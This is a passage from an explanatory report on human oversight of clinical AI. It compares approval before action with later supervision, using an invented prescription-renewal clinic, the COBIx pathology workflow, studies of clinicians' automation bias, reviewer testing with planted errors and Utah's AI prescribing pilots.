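| Doctors approving every case catch 80%, and all doctors make false changes in only 0.1% of cases | 20.0 | 5.0 | 7.5 | 10.0 |
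| Doctors approving flagged cases are in a hurry and catch 60% | 20.0 | 17.8 | 12.5 | 10.8 |
| Only half of the later catches come in time | 20.0 | 17.8 | 8.3 | 14.6 |

Requiring a doctor to approve every case gives the best result when doctors catch most AI errors and almost never change a correct renewal. A doctor who caught every AI error but wrongly changed 1% of correct renewals would still cause about 10 wrong actions.

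Reviewing actions afterwards can protect patients better than approving them beforehand when a queue makes doctors hurry, as it might if patients keep phoning and the pharmacy closes at six. If a doctor reviewing without time pressure catches 90% of the flagged errors, and 80% of those are caught in time to protect the patient, review prevents harm from 72% of the flagged errors. Approval beforehand does better only if doctors catch more than 72% of them.

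The accuracy of the flag matters most. If it is no better than chance, the clinic gains almost nothing from requiring approval for flagged cases. Under the original assumptions, the flagged tenth has to contain at least 18% of the errors before this arrangement is better than requiring approval for every case. That threshold is low, but a clinic that has never checked its unflagged cases can't know whether its flag meets it.

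### Selective delegation in pathology

Jia and colleagues propose a way for a hospital laboratory to assign each case to the AI alone, a clinician alone, or a clinician who also sees the AI's answer. The choice would depend on six factors: the type of task, the patient's clinical context, how critical the decision is, the AI's confidence score, and the known weaknesses of the AI and of the humans. They consider the method better suited to image reading than to intensive care, where a patient's condition changes quickly and treatment has to change with it.

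Their example is COBIx, software that reads microscope slides of biopsies from the large bowel. These biopsies account for about a tenth of the tissue samples that laboratories receive, and 30% to 40% of them are normal. A slide would go through these steps:

1. The software checks the slide. If it is blurred or folded, or shows the wrong kind of tissue, it goes to a pathologist.
2. Some patients' histories also send their slides to a pathologist. A transplant patient might have graft-versus-host disease, in which donated cells attack the body, and COBIx has not learned to recognise it.
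3. COBIx classifies each remaining slide as normal or as one of four kinds of abnormal, depending on whether the abnormality is urgent and whether it involves abnormal growth such as a tumour. It also gives a confidence score.
4. A pathologist reviews every abnormal slide with the AI's answer in view, however confident the AI is. A pathologist also reviews every low-confidence slide, and can ask for the AI's answer.
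5. If COBIx is confident that the slide is normal, the laboratory consults the report from the endoscopy, the camera examination during which a doctor took the biopsy. If the bowel looked normal too, the AI's result can go out without a pathologist. If it looked abnormal, a pathologist reviews the slide.

Jia and colleagues cite some evidence for the general approach. In a breast-screening study by Leibig and colleagues, a similar division of work raised sensitivity (the share of cancers found) by 2.6% and specificity (the share of healthy people correctly cleared) by 1.0%, compared with radiologists working without AI. For COBIx, Jia and colleagues describe only a potential workflow and give no error rate for the slides that no pathologist would see. Two of the three authors who contributed the COBIx example co-founded Histofy, a company in which they own shares, so independent figures would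 be especially useful.

The main danger is that COBIx misses a disease and gives "normal" a high confidence score, because the slide may then never reach a pathologist. Jia and colleagues acknowledge that neural networks, the kind of AI involved, tend to be overconfident, and that researchers disagree about how best to calculate confidence. The score is still useful for sorting, since correct answers tend to get higher scores than wrong ones. But even if the scores are accurate, one in ten answers with a score of 0.9 will be wrong.

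The invented renewal service has the same problem. When a doctor has to approve the flagged tenth, about 8 wrong actions remain, and the service never flagged 6 of them. A doctor who made no mistakes could remove only the other two. Unflagged errors may also come in batches. If the laboratory changed the units of its kidney test and the service misread the new numbers, it could send out wrong renewals with high confidence for a whole afternoon.

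The endoscopy report is the best protection in the COBIx workflow because it comes from a person who looked at the bowel, independently of the AI. But it helps only with diseases visible on camera. In microscopic colitis, a cause of chronic watery diarrhoea, the bowel usually looks normal and the diagnosis depends on the biopsy. If COBIx classified such a slide as normal with high confidence, the endoscopy report would probably describe a normal bowel too. A laboratory could send all slides from patients with chronic diarrhoea to a pathologist, whatever the AI's score. Jia and colleagues suggest a similar rule for spirochetosis, a bacterial infection that barely changes the tissue, in case COBIx turns out to miss it. But such a rule works only if a doctor suspects the disease and mentions it on the request form.

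Shojaei, Yakar and colleagues (2026), in *The AI Act and the MDR post-market requirements for semiautonomous AI SaMD*, analyse a workflow for prostate scans that relies more heavily on the AI's confidence. If the AI is highly confident that a scan shows no significant cancer, its answer becomes the final diagnosis, and radiologists review all the other scans. The patient's clinical details go into the same model as the scan, so they don't provide a separate check as the endoscopy report does. Shojaei and colleagues cite a 12.5% reduction in radiologists' workload from AI triage of prostate scans, but their paper is a legal analysis and they collected no performance data. They put the system in the EU's highest risk class for medical devices and found that guidance on human oversight was still lacking.

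The invented clinic could add a similar separate check that flags a renewal, even when the software is confident, if the patient has recently been in hospital, has started a drug from another prescriber or has had no kidney test for a year. It would have to sample the unflagged renewals afterwards to find out how many errors still get through.

Selective delegation also has drawbacks that do not appear in an error count. Normal slides are usually the quickest to read, so handing a third of the slides to an AI saves much less than a third of the pathologists' time. Jia and colleagues also worry about training, because pathologists learn on simple cases, and those who rarely see a normal slide may start to find disease where there is none.

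They argue that delegation is fairer to clinicians in one respect. A doctor who has to approve every AI answer without the means to judge it can become a "liability sink", the person who takes the blame for the machine's mistakes. Taking the doctor out of routine cases removes that burden, although the blame may pass to whoever audits those cases at the company.

### A doctor for every insulin dose

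AESIA would be reluctant to delegate any of this, since it usually recommends approval beforehand for high-risk uses, even when there are a great many actions to approve. It objects to supervision because the harm may be hard to reverse by the time anyone steps in.

This is a good argument for many medical actions. Too much insulin can cause a fatal fall in blood sugar, and nobody can remove the insulin once it has been given. A firm default also makes it harder for a hospital to drop approval just to save on staff, because it has to explain why its case is an exception. Some actions can also easily wait. In AESIA's other worked example, software proposes welfare payments and an official decides on each family's case. AESIA cites the lack of urgency as a reason for choosing approval.

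In AESIA's insulin pump example, the patient fills the pump and takes each dose only after the doctor has validated it. Automated pumps on the market adjust delivery too often for that. At one adjustment every five minutes, a single patient would need 288 approvals a day, and a clinic with 50 such patients would need 14,400. Even with enough doctors, waiting for approval would be dangerous, because the pump has to cut delivery promptly when blood sugar is falling, and a person with type 1 diabetes who gets no insulin can become seriously ill within hours.

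The doctor might not catch the relevant errors either. To show why oversight matters, AESIA describes a device fault that corrupts the blood readings and leads the AI to propose the wrong dose. But in its pump example, the doctor checks the dose against readings that the same system collected, so if the readings are wrong, a dangerous dose can look sensible. A finger-prick test by the patient would be a better check than the doctor's approval.

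AESIA might reply that its examples are teaching aids, and it does say that they are not specifications for real systems. The pump in its example also seems slower than those on the market, and a doctor could perhaps approve a few doses a day for a small number of patients. So the example is not advice against automated pumps, but a hospital that applied it literally to one would make its patients less safe.

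A better arrangement is for a clinician to approve the pump's settings, such as its glucose target and the most insulin it may deliver, and let the pump adjust the flow within those limits. Changes to the settings are rare and can usually wait a day. They also deserve careful review, because a bad setting affects every dose until someone corrects it. Individual adjustments are frequent and mostly small, and the next one can often make up for a poor one. AESIA's default therefore makes sense for high-risk actions that can wait and that a reviewer can check against independent evidence. A hospital can reasonably depart from it for other actions, as long as limits and supervision are in place.

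### What patients say they accept

Surveys suggest that patients want a clinician involved, but they don't establish whether the clinician must approve decisions beforehand. *Patient comfort with AI's clinical decisions tied to provider oversight* (Vaidya, 2026) reports a Gallup survey in which over half of US adults were comfortable with AI making diagnosis or treatment decisions, but only if a clinician can review and override them. A doctor supervising the invented service can do both, so supervision would meet this condition as worded. But some respondents may have imagined a doctor looking at every case, and they might feel misled by a service in which nobody looks at 900 out of 1,000 renewals.

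Respondents in other polls were more cautious. The Pew Research Center reported in October 2026 that Americans are open to AI for tasks from scheduling to diagnosis but generally want human review. In Pasquini (2026), *Americans Are Open to AI in Healthcare*, 47% expected AI to worsen the relationship between patients and doctors, and 10% expected AI to improve it. The local news report *Americans want human oversight of AI in health care, Pew survey finds* (2026) adds that 60% would be uncomfortable if their provider relied on AI for their diagnosis and treatment.

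The result most relevant to prescribing is from Verasight's *Where people draw the line on AI in healthcare* (2026), a poll of 1,000 adults. It found that 62.9% would trust only a human provider to adjust their medicines. This supports requiring approval for dose changes at the invented clinic, but it is less relevant to renewals at the same dose. It may also have little relevance to people who already wear automated insulin pumps, since many of them chose to let a machine adjust their medicine.

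It is unclear whether patients are becoming more accepting of AI. Vaidya reports that they are growing more comfortable with AI decisions, but CIDRAP's *Polls show most Americans still prefer providers to AI for health advice* describes an Ohio State University poll in which 42% were open to AI as part of their care, down from 52% in 2024. The two polls asked different questions, and people may well dislike the general idea of AI in medicine but accept a particular use of it under a doctor's control.

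None of these polls can show which arrangement is safer. With the invented clinic's original figures, requiring a doctor to approve every renewal would please many patients but leave more than twice as many wrong prescriptions as requiring approval for only the flagged tenth. The clinic could instead tell patients how the service works and let them ask for a doctor to approve their renewals. If 100 patients a day outside the flagged group did so, the doctor would have three minutes per case instead of six, and the clinic would need to check that the doctor was still catching 90% of the errors.

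## Making approval before action a real check

Requiring a clinician's approval protects patients only if the clinician notices when the AI is wrong. In the invented clinic, doctors who reviewed every renewal caught 60% of the wrong ones, and approval would have stopped reducing errors if they had caught fewer than 49%. Clinicians in experiments have caught from about a fifth to three quarters of a machine's errors, so a real clinic can't assume that its clinicians would reach that threshold.

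### How many errors clinicians catch

Doctors accepted wrong answers from computers long before chatbots existed. *Black Box Warning*, an article on AI in infectious-disease medicine, describes a study of computer-read heart tracings. Clinicians accepted a mistaken diagnosis of atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat, in a quarter of cases, and 10% led to unnecessary heart-rhythm drugs and blood thinners. In another study, wrong alerts from prescribing software increased prescribing errors overall.

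In a well-known 2023 experiment on automation bias, Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to sort 50 mammograms into the standard categories of suspicion for breast cancer, with suggestions from what the radiologists were told was an AI system. Twelve of the suggestions were wrong. When the suggestion was right, radiologists at every level of experience chose the correct category about 80% of the time. When it was wrong, the least experienced were correct 20% of the time and the most experienced 46%. In *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of how AI affects doctors' reasoning, Sánchez (2026) treats simulated reading sessions like this one as a signal that needs further testing. A wrong category also isn't always a missed cancer, because neighbouring categories can lead to the same follow-up.

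Primary-care doctors did no better with AI-drafted messages to patients. PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses* summarises a 2025 simulation by Biro and colleagues, in which 20 doctors from 13 clinics around Baltimore and Washington reviewed 18 drafts each. Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages* describes the four drafts that contained errors. One misspelled the name of a drug and another gave outdated advice on COVID-19 vaccines. A third overlooked urgent signs of a possible blood clot. The fourth treated a child's diabetic ketoacidosis, a life-threatening complication of diabetes, as a stomach bug.

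At least 13 of the 20 doctors missed each error, and on average a doctor missed two thirds of them. Only one doctor corrected all four. Between 35% and 45% sent the faulty drafts unedited, so at least a fifth must have edited the faulty draft and left the mistake in it. Doctors can evidently edit a message without checking its medical content. Afterwards, 90% said they trusted the AI's performance and 75% believed that the drafts were safe to use.

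Doctors seem more cautious in real clinics. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* found that clinicians in live pilots rarely used the AI's drafts and edited nearly all the ones they used. This is mildly reassuring, but the pilots counted edits and included no planted errors, so they don't show how many mistakes were sent to patients.

Training physicians in AI does not seem to remove the problem. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial with 44 physicians in Pakistan in the summer of 2025. All had completed 20 hours of training on large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots, including how to evaluate their output critically. Each physician had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult advice from ChatGPT-4o. About 70% consulted it, according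 to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*.

Half of the physicians received the chatbot's advice unaltered. For the other half, the researchers planted errors in the advice on three of the six cases. Assessors who did not know which advice a physician had received scored diagnostic reasoning at 84.9% in the group with unaltered advice and 73.3% in the other group. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14 percentage points. The first-choice diagnosis was right in 90.5% of cases with unaltered advice and 76.1% with the planted errors.

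The scores cover all six cases, so the damage in the three faulty ones was probably greater than the average. But the comparison group had good advice rather than none, so part of the gap may be help that the group with faulty advice never received. The trial also had no untrained physicians for comparison, so the 20 hours of training may have helped somewhat.

The results were better when doctors had to answer first. Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, gave 46 dermatology physicians from 21 countries 16 questions each. The physicians answered alone, then saw an AI's answer with its sources and could change their own. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. The AI's advice led them to correct 110 wrong answers and change 23 right answers to wrong ones. In 48 cases the physician was right at first and the AI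 was wrong, and the physician kept the right answer in 31 (65%). This is a generous measure of how often physicians catch AI errors because it leaves out cases where the physician was also wrong at first.

Review can do much better than that. *For the Record*, a review of voice technology in clinical notes, reports that human review cut clinically significant errors in computer-transcribed notes from 63.6% to 7.8%. It probably helped that errors were too common for anyone to assume a draft was clean, and that clinicians who have dictated a note know roughly what it should contain. A doctor reviewing prescription renewals usually has neither advantage.

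### Why errors get through

The most obvious cause is lack of time. In one simulation in *For the record*, clinicians took an average of 4.5 minutes to edit each AI-drafted note. Dartmouth's *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients* (2026) reports that researchers who analyzed 146,000 conversations between patients and primary-care doctors concluded that doctors may spend longer editing an AI's reply than they would have spent writing one. A hospital that bought the software to save time may therefore be reluctant to allow enough time for checking. HIFA's *The Lancet* (2026), a summary of a viewpoint by Abulibdeh and colleagues, lists time pressure among the reasons reviews shrink to cursory approval. But time can't be the whole explanation, because the physicians in Pakistan had more than twelve minutes per case.

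It is hard to stay alert for rare errors. Biro and colleagues suggest that their doctors' vigilance may have slipped because most of the drafts were fine, even though 4 of the 18 (22%) were faulty. At the invented clinic, only 2% of renewals are wrong. A doctor there who spent two minutes on each case would review 300 in a ten-hour day and see about six errors. If the doctor reviewed only the flagged tenth, 14 of 100 cases would be wrong, so a good flag would also make it easier to stay alert. The problem gets worse as the AI improves, because the reviewer sees even fewer errors.

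Plausible wording also hides mistakes, especially omissions, because nothing on the page looks wrong. The draft about the sick child gave generic advice on stomach viruses, and only 5 of the 20 doctors noticed what it left out.

References can make a wrong answer even more convincing. When the dermatology physicians in Chanda and colleagues' study were right and the AI was wrong, they kept their own answer in 23 of 25 cases if they judged that none of the AI's sources supported its answer, but in only 8 of 23 if they judged that at least one did. These numbers are small, and some physicians may have rated the sources generously because the AI's answer had already persuaded them. A real source can still mislead if it concerns a different kind of patient.

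Seeing the AI's answer first narrows what the reviewer considers, an effect psychologists call anchoring. A 2026 experiment by Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues, in *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, suggests that the form of the answer matters too. They gave 101 American radiologists 20 cases each and randomly assigned them to work alone or with one of three kinds of advice from GPT-4. When the AI's diagnosis was wrong, radiologists followed it in 25% to 31% of cases if they saw only that diagnosis, and in 63% to 80% if it topped a list of five. Spitzer and colleagues suspect that a list looks complete and so discourages people from considering other diagnoses.

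Sometimes the reviewer has only the software's output to go on, as when a doctor sees a summary of a hospital letter but not the letter itself. Even when doctors can check the output, they become more likely to defer to the machine as checking gets harder, according to *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, an article on medical education.

Reviewers also don't always correct an AI's error when they see evidence against it. In *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, Vinas, Blanco and Matute (2026) ran two experiments in which an AI wrongly classified fictitious patients as having high or low sensitivity. The physicians struggled to learn from evidence that contradicted the classification. Information on the screen helps only if the reviewer gives it more weight than the AI's label.

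Over time, reviewers may lose the skill they need to disagree with the AI. The main evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which doctors look for adenomas, growths in the bowel that can turn into cancer. In a 2025 study of four Polish centres, Budzyń and colleagues compared colonoscopies done without AI before and after the centres began using AI routinely. The share in which doctors found at least one adenoma fell from 28.4% to 22.4%.

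This was a before-and-after comparison, so changes in patients or workload could explain some or all of the fall. Sánchez notes that evidence of this kind does not establish how large or lasting the effect is. The study also measured how well doctors worked without AI and did not test how well they checked an AI's proposals. In a randomised trial by Repici and colleagues, which Sánchez also reviews, AI raised the adenoma detection rate from 40.4% to 54.8%. A hospital might reasonably accept some loss of unaided skill in return for that gain, but it should then be less confident that its doctors will notice when the AI fails.

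### Whether a clinician can be the safeguard

Some critics conclude that hospitals shouldn't rely on this kind of review at all. *Clinician in the loop*, a BMJ article by Toro-Tobon and colleagues (2026), describes a doctor who scans a patient's thyroid gland and judges a lump to be a harmless cyst. An AI tool flags the same lump as highly suspicious for cancer. If the doctor accepts the AI's answer, the patient may receive unnecessary and possibly harmful care. If the doctor overrides it, they have to document the decision, reassure the patient and justify not taking a biopsy. If the AI turns out to be right, the patient suffers from the delay and the doctor may be liable.

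This doctor has just done the scan, and so is unusually well placed to disagree with the AI. Even so, accepting the AI's answer is easier and safer for the doctor, though perhaps not for the patient. Better information alone wouldn't change the doctor's incentive to accept it.

Toro-Tobon and colleagues argue that the arrangement moves responsibility for safety from developers to doctors, and assumes that doctors already short of time and attention can reliably catch the errors of complex systems while caring for patients. They add that tools such as locally built risk scores in emergency departments and general-purpose chatbots in primary care are often unregulated, so the doctor's review may be the first serious check on them.

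The legal scholar W. Nicholson Price II similarly argues that most clinicians lack the time or expertise to evaluate medical AI, according to The Regulatory Review's *Improving Regulatory Oversight of Medical AI*. One of his examples is software that detected pneumonia on X-rays well at the hospital where developers built it but failed elsewhere, because it had learned features of that hospital's surroundings. A doctor who approves one X-ray at a time would have little chance of discovering this, because the error shows up only when someone compares results across many patients or hospitals.

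Price wants hospitals to give clinicians clear and limited roles, with training and continued monitoring, for as long as they stay in the loop. In the longer term, he wants regulators to test AI systems under minimal clinician oversight, and experts to check random samples once the systems are in use. He expects this to help places with few specialists, which are least able to have someone check every answer.

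Some evidence supports testing the AI by itself. In a randomised trial that Sánchez reviews, doctors scored 76% on diagnostic reasoning with access to GPT-4 and 74% without it, while GPT-4 alone scored 92%. The model alone also did better than every group of radiologists in Spitzer and colleagues' experiment. But a written case already contains the relevant facts, whereas with a real patient someone first has to notice that a child is breathing oddly or that the tablets in a patient's bag aren't the ones on the medication list.

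Van de Sande, Economou-Zavlanos and van Genderen are more hopeful about review. They agree that a clinician's involvement is not meaningful oversight by itself. According to Duke Health's *Comment*, they think human judgment can protect patients if the clinician knows the system, has time to assess its output, has the authority to challenge it, and can intervene in practice. They want hospitals to build in these conditions from a system's purchase until its retirement, so that safety doesn't depend on individual vigilance.

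These four conditions are a sensible minimum, and many failures come from missing one of them. A doctor with 36 seconds per renewal lacks time, and a junior doctor who must ring a consultant before rejecting anything lacks authority. However, the physicians in the Pakistani trial largely met all four conditions, with training, plenty of time and complete freedom to ignore the chatbot, and the planted errors still hurt their performance.

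They may have lacked a reason to doubt one answer more than another. A 2026 randomised trial supports this explanation. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, 72 AI-trained physicians assessed six cases with optional advice from ChatGPT-5.1, again with planted errors in three. Half of them also saw the chatbot's general accuracy on a standard test and, for each case, an accuracy rating with a red, amber or green light. The researchers produced each rating by averaging those of three AI models from different families. Physicians who saw this information scored 7.6 percentage points higher than those who didn't (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

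The true benefit could therefore be small, and the trial can't show which of the two cues produced it. Models trained on similar material may also make the same mistake, so the screen could show green beside a wrong answer. Still, the trial is direct randomised evidence that changing the review screen can reduce the harm from bad advice. It also suggests that Price and van de Sande's group disagree less than they appear to, since a clinician with a defined task and a specific warning has a much more manageable job than one who must distrust everything equally.

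### Building the review step

At the invented clinic, a doctor must approve the 100 renewals a day that the software flags as risky. The doctor is supposed to have six minutes for each and catch 90% of the errors. The experiments suggest that this is ambitious, so the clinic needs to design the approval step carefully.

The first step should be a cap on cases per reviewer. At six minutes each, a doctor could review 50 renewals in a five-hour session only by working without a break, so 40 is more realistic. The day's 100 cases would then take two and a half sessions instead of two. Once a doctor reaches the cap, the software should pass the next case to someone else. Mitchell and colleagues also recommend rotating reviewers and training them to recognise their own fatigue. None of the experiments above compared different caseloads, so 40 has no evidence behind it. A clinic could time some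 careful reviews, base its first cap on those times, and lower it if tests show that faster reviewers miss more.

Where feasible, the doctor should record a judgment before seeing the AI's. For a renewal, this takes little extra effort. The screen shows the patient's readings, test results and current drugs, and the doctor chooses "renew", "change" or "refuse" before the AI's proposal appears. If the two differ, the doctor reviews the case again.

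The evidence for having doctors answer before they see the AI's advice is mixed. Chanda and colleagues had every physician answer first, so their study can't show whether it helped, and the physicians still gave up 17 of 48 correct answers. Spitzer and colleagues cite research in which advice improved accuracy when doctors received it before forming a hypothesis but did little afterwards. *AI Consilium* (2026), a paper on AI second opinions, cites a randomised trial by Everett and colleagues in which doctors using AI outperformed those using conventional resources, whether they saw the AI's opinion before or after giving their own. Answering first may therefore protect doctors against bad advice but reduce the benefit of good advice. That trade-off is reasonable for a reviewer whose job is to catch errors, but less so for a doctor who wants help with a difficult diagnosis.

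When software drafts replies to patients, a doctor could read the patient's message and mark it "urgent" or "not urgent" before seeing the draft. Writing a reply first would defeat the purpose of the software. Marking urgency first would be meant to catch errors like those with the blood clot and the sick child, but nobody seems to have tested it.

The original evidence should appear beside the proposal. At the invented clinic, the screen would show the kidney result from the laboratory's own system, with its date and units, and the hospital letter itself. The support for this step is indirect. People defer more when checking is harder, and review worked well for dictated notes, which clinicians could compare with their own memory. None of the trials above measured how many more errors doctors catch when the source document is already open.

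The AI's own explanation is a poor substitute. *The EU AI Act*, a guide for healthcare facilities, recommends "explainability dashboards" to counter automation bias, but experiments give little reason to rely on them:

- In a randomised study by Jabbour and colleagues, which *AI Consilium* cites, systematically biased AI made clinicians' diagnoses less accurate, and visual explanations did not eliminate the effect.
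- Solan (2026), in *Study*, reports a randomised trial in which misleading explanations made junior medical students less accurate. Correct explanations did not significantly help them.
- Experienced primary-care doctors resisted wrong advice better than students did in research that Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* describes. They could test an explanation against what they already knew.

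Spitzer and colleagues obtained the most favourable result. Radiologists who saw step-by-step reasoning were 12.2 percentage points more accurate than those without AI and 7.2 points more than those who saw a bare diagnosis. Spitzer and colleagues credit the reasoning with helping radiologists spot errors. Yet radiologists who saw the reasoning still followed the AI in 30% of the cases it got wrong, about as often as those who saw a bare diagnosis. Much of the gain may not have come from spotting errors, since asking for reasoning also made the AI slightly more accurate. A hospital that wants explanations should probably choose step-by-step reasoning over a list of options, but the reviewer should treat the reasoning as more AI output to check.

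Nothing should count as approved by default. The screen should have no preselected "approve" button and no way to release unopened cases in bulk, and an unanswered case should stay pending. Rejecting a proposal should take no more effort than approving it. In the thyroid example, a tired doctor has a reason to approve if approval takes one click and refusal takes a form and a phone call. None of the trials tested these design choices separately, so the case for them rests on what approval means and on the incentives they create.

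Finally, the clinic needs a set procedure for cases when no reviewer is available, because waiting can easily cancel the benefit of approval and staff will be tempted to improvise. For example, a flagged renewal still waiting at three o'clock could be sent to the duty doctor by name, with the number of tablets the patient has left. If the duty doctor hasn't answered by half past four, a receptionist could phone the covering practice while the pharmacy is still open. The case should never go back to the software for automatic release. There is no experimental evidence for any particular procedure.

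### Testing reviewers with deliberate errors

The most direct way for a clinic to measure its reviewers' catch rate is to plant errors and count how many the reviewers find. It can't calculate the rate from their ordinary work, because it doesn't know about the errors they missed. A low number of overrides could mean good AI or inattentive doctors.

AESIA calls this a "forced error" mode. The provider builds it, and the deployer uses it before the system goes live and later in training. In AESIA's insulin example, the system proposes an unsuitable dose based on abnormal blood values. The doctor has to notice the error, mark the proposal as wrong and enter the correct dose. Approving the dose despite feeling uneasy doesn't count as catching the error.

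AESIA would allow the mode only in a test environment, because a planted error in the live system could become a real one. *A Secure User Interface for Preclinical Evaluation of AI*, a tutorial on testing AI for patient messages, also recommends an isolated environment, partly to protect the data in live records. But doctors in a separate test know they are being tested, and are probably more alert than they would be at the end of an ordinary clinic. Airport security can avoid this problem by testing staff while they work, with images of fake weapons projected onto scans of real luggage.

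The invented clinic could run the test on a copy of its approval screen, using 500 old renewals with the patients' names removed. It would plant errors in 50 and leave the rest correct. The errors should resemble ones that have happened or that staff fear, including omissions. Doctors would work at their normal pace, and the clinic would count both the errors they fix and the correct renewals they wrongly change. At two minutes per case, the test would take almost 17 hours of doctors' time.

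Suppose the doctors catch 30 of the 50 errors. The estimated catch rate is 30/50, or 60%, but another 50 errors might have given a different result. A 95% confidence interval shows the range of true rates that fit the result reasonably well. The Wilson method, which suits small samples, calculates it as:

(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

Here p is the observed rate of 0.6, n is the number of planted errors, 50, and z is 1.96, the standard value for 95% confidence. The result is 59.3% plus or minus 13.1 points, or roughly 46% to 72%.

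That range includes 49%, the point below which approving every case did more harm than good with the clinic's other figures. The clinic therefore can't yet tell whether this kind of approval reduces errors. More planted errors would narrow the range:

| Planted errors | Caught | Estimated catch rate | 95% confidence interval |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | 6 | 60% | 31% to 83% |
| 50 | 30 | 60% | 46% to 72% |
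| 100 | 60 | 60% | 50% to 69% |
| 200 | 120 | 60% | 53% to 67% |

The first row shows why ranking doctors would be unreliable. If five doctors each review ten of the planted errors, one who catches six and one who catches eight may well be equally good at catching errors. The calculation assumes that every error has the same chance of being caught, so if the doctors or the errors differ a lot, the clinic should be less certain than the table shows.

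The false-change rate is even harder to estimate. If doctors wrongly change 5 of the 450 correct renewals, the estimate is 1.1%, with an interval from about 0.5% to 2.6%. Approving every case stopped being useful when this rate rose above about 1.2%, so the test can't show whether the rate is low enough either. If the true rate is close to 1.1%, the clinic would need more than 30,000 correct cases to find out. It may do better to read the false changes one by one and ask how much harm each would have done.

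The live catch rate is probably lower than the test suggests, because only one live case in fifty is wrong, compared with one test case in ten. The clinic can roughly estimate the gap by having a second doctor recheck a random sample of approved renewals, much as Price proposes, without seeing the first doctor's decision.

Knowing which errors doctors missed is often more useful than knowing the overall rate. Suppose they caught 22 of 25 wrong doses but only 8 of 25 renewals for patients whose kidney test was overdue. Nothing on the screen looks wrong when a test is overdue, so telling the doctors to be more careful would probably achieve little. The clinic could instead have the software hold every renewal without a recent kidney test and show the doctor in plain words that the test is missing.

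## Supervising a system that acts without approval

At the invented clinic, doctors approve the 100 renewals a day that the software flags as risky. The other 900 go straight to the pharmacy, and about six of them are wrong. Nobody has to check these before patients start taking the tablets, so the clinic relies on people who watch the service while it runs.

These supervisors monitor the system's inputs, its outputs and what happens to patients afterwards. They take over cases the system refers to them, review a sample of the cases it handled alone, and correct the mistakes they find.

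Problems often show up first in the inputs. If the laboratory's connection fails, the share of requests with a recent kidney result drops within the hour, probably long before any patient is harmed. Outputs can change almost as quickly, for example when refusals jump or the software flags hardly anything all morning. Outcomes such as blood tests and hospital admissions are the most important measures, but they take the longest to change.

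A case the system hands over is safe only once a named person has accepted it. Poursoltan and colleagues list missed and delayed handovers among the things to measure, along with the staff time that follow-up takes. Missed handovers are hard to count because they never reach the queue, so supervisors can find them only among the cases the system handled on its own.

Poursoltan and colleagues would also measure the time to correction, which a clinic can compare with how long an error takes to cause harm. If patients usually collect their tablets two hours after a renewal and the doctor reads the sample on Fridays, a cancel button will seldom help, because most patients will already have their tablets and the doctor will have to phone them.

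### Watching one patient and watching the service

*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes the people who use an AI system from those who oversee it. In its radiology example, a tool examines head scans for bleeding, highlights suspicious areas and gives a probability. The users are radiologists or emergency doctors, who look at the scan and make the urgent decisions about that patient. A senior radiologist oversees the system by auditing diagnoses, and clinical safety officers watch for drift, a change in the tool's performance over time.

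The two groups can see different mistakes. Suppose the tool starts to miss small bleeds after the hospital replaces a scanner. Each front-line radiologist might notice one odd miss in a month and dismiss it, whereas a senior colleague who compares the misses could see what they have in common. But the senior colleague may not look until next week, too late to help a patient who is bleeding tonight.

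A front-line doctor can apparently be both user and overseer, since Gaube and colleagues give a radiologist who corrects an AI-written report as one example of real-time oversight. They distinguish this from systemic oversight, in which someone such as a developer monitors many cases and retrains or redesigns the system. They also describe compliance oversight, in which a hospital's compliance officer, for example, might order retraining because of patients' reports.

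They insist that oversight has to be deliberate. The hospital must assign it to particular people, train them, and give them time and a way to reach each other. At the invented clinic, the duty doctor could take the handed-over cases and cancel wrong renewals, while a pharmacist and a safety lead read the weekly sample and follow the trends. The duty doctor would also need somewhere to write notes such as "third odd kidney result today", and the pharmacist would need to read them.

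### Utah's prescribing pilots

Utah's agreements with companies provide for a gradual move from approval to supervision. The state temporarily waives particular rules so that a company can test its AI on real patients. By October 2026, Doctronic, Legion, Nolla and August AI had pilots, according to *Utah's AI physician experiment expands* (Bruce, 2026).

Doctronic's pilot, which began in January 2026, renews existing prescriptions, much as the invented service does. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) sets out its terms. The parties signed the agreement in October 2025, although its title still calls it a draft. A patient proves their identity, photographs the pill bottle or label, and answers questions about side effects, other drugs, allergies and recent illness. The software also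 checks a prescription network for a newer prescription. It can renew listed drugs for 30, 60 or 90 days, but it can't start a drug, change a treatment plan or renew a controlled substance.

The software has to pass complex or contradictory cases to a doctor. Patients and pharmacists can also ask for a doctor at any point. Pharmacists can see that an AI issued the renewal, and they are a useful extra check because they are often the last people who can stop a wrong one before the patient has the tablets.

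Nolla Health's AI issues initial prescriptions, but only for acne and from a short list of topical treatments (Becker's Hospital Review, *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*, 2026). Both pilots loosen oversight in stages.

| Stage | Doctronic, renewals | Nolla, acne treatments |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A physician approves every case beforehand | First 250 patients | First 100 patients |
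| A physician reviews every case afterwards | Next 1,000 patients | Up to the 500th patient |
| A physician reviews a sample afterwards | 5% to 10% of renewals, monthly | A weekly sample |

Doctronic must send the state a monthly report with the number of renewals its AI accepted and denied, and how often physicians agreed. The state can end the agreement at any time and for any reason. The Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns with Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation* (2026) says the system must demonstrate "consistent safety" before it leaves the first stage. The agreement names the measures, such as the rate at which physicians agree with the AI, but doesn't set the scores required to pass, so the state will have to judge what is good enough.

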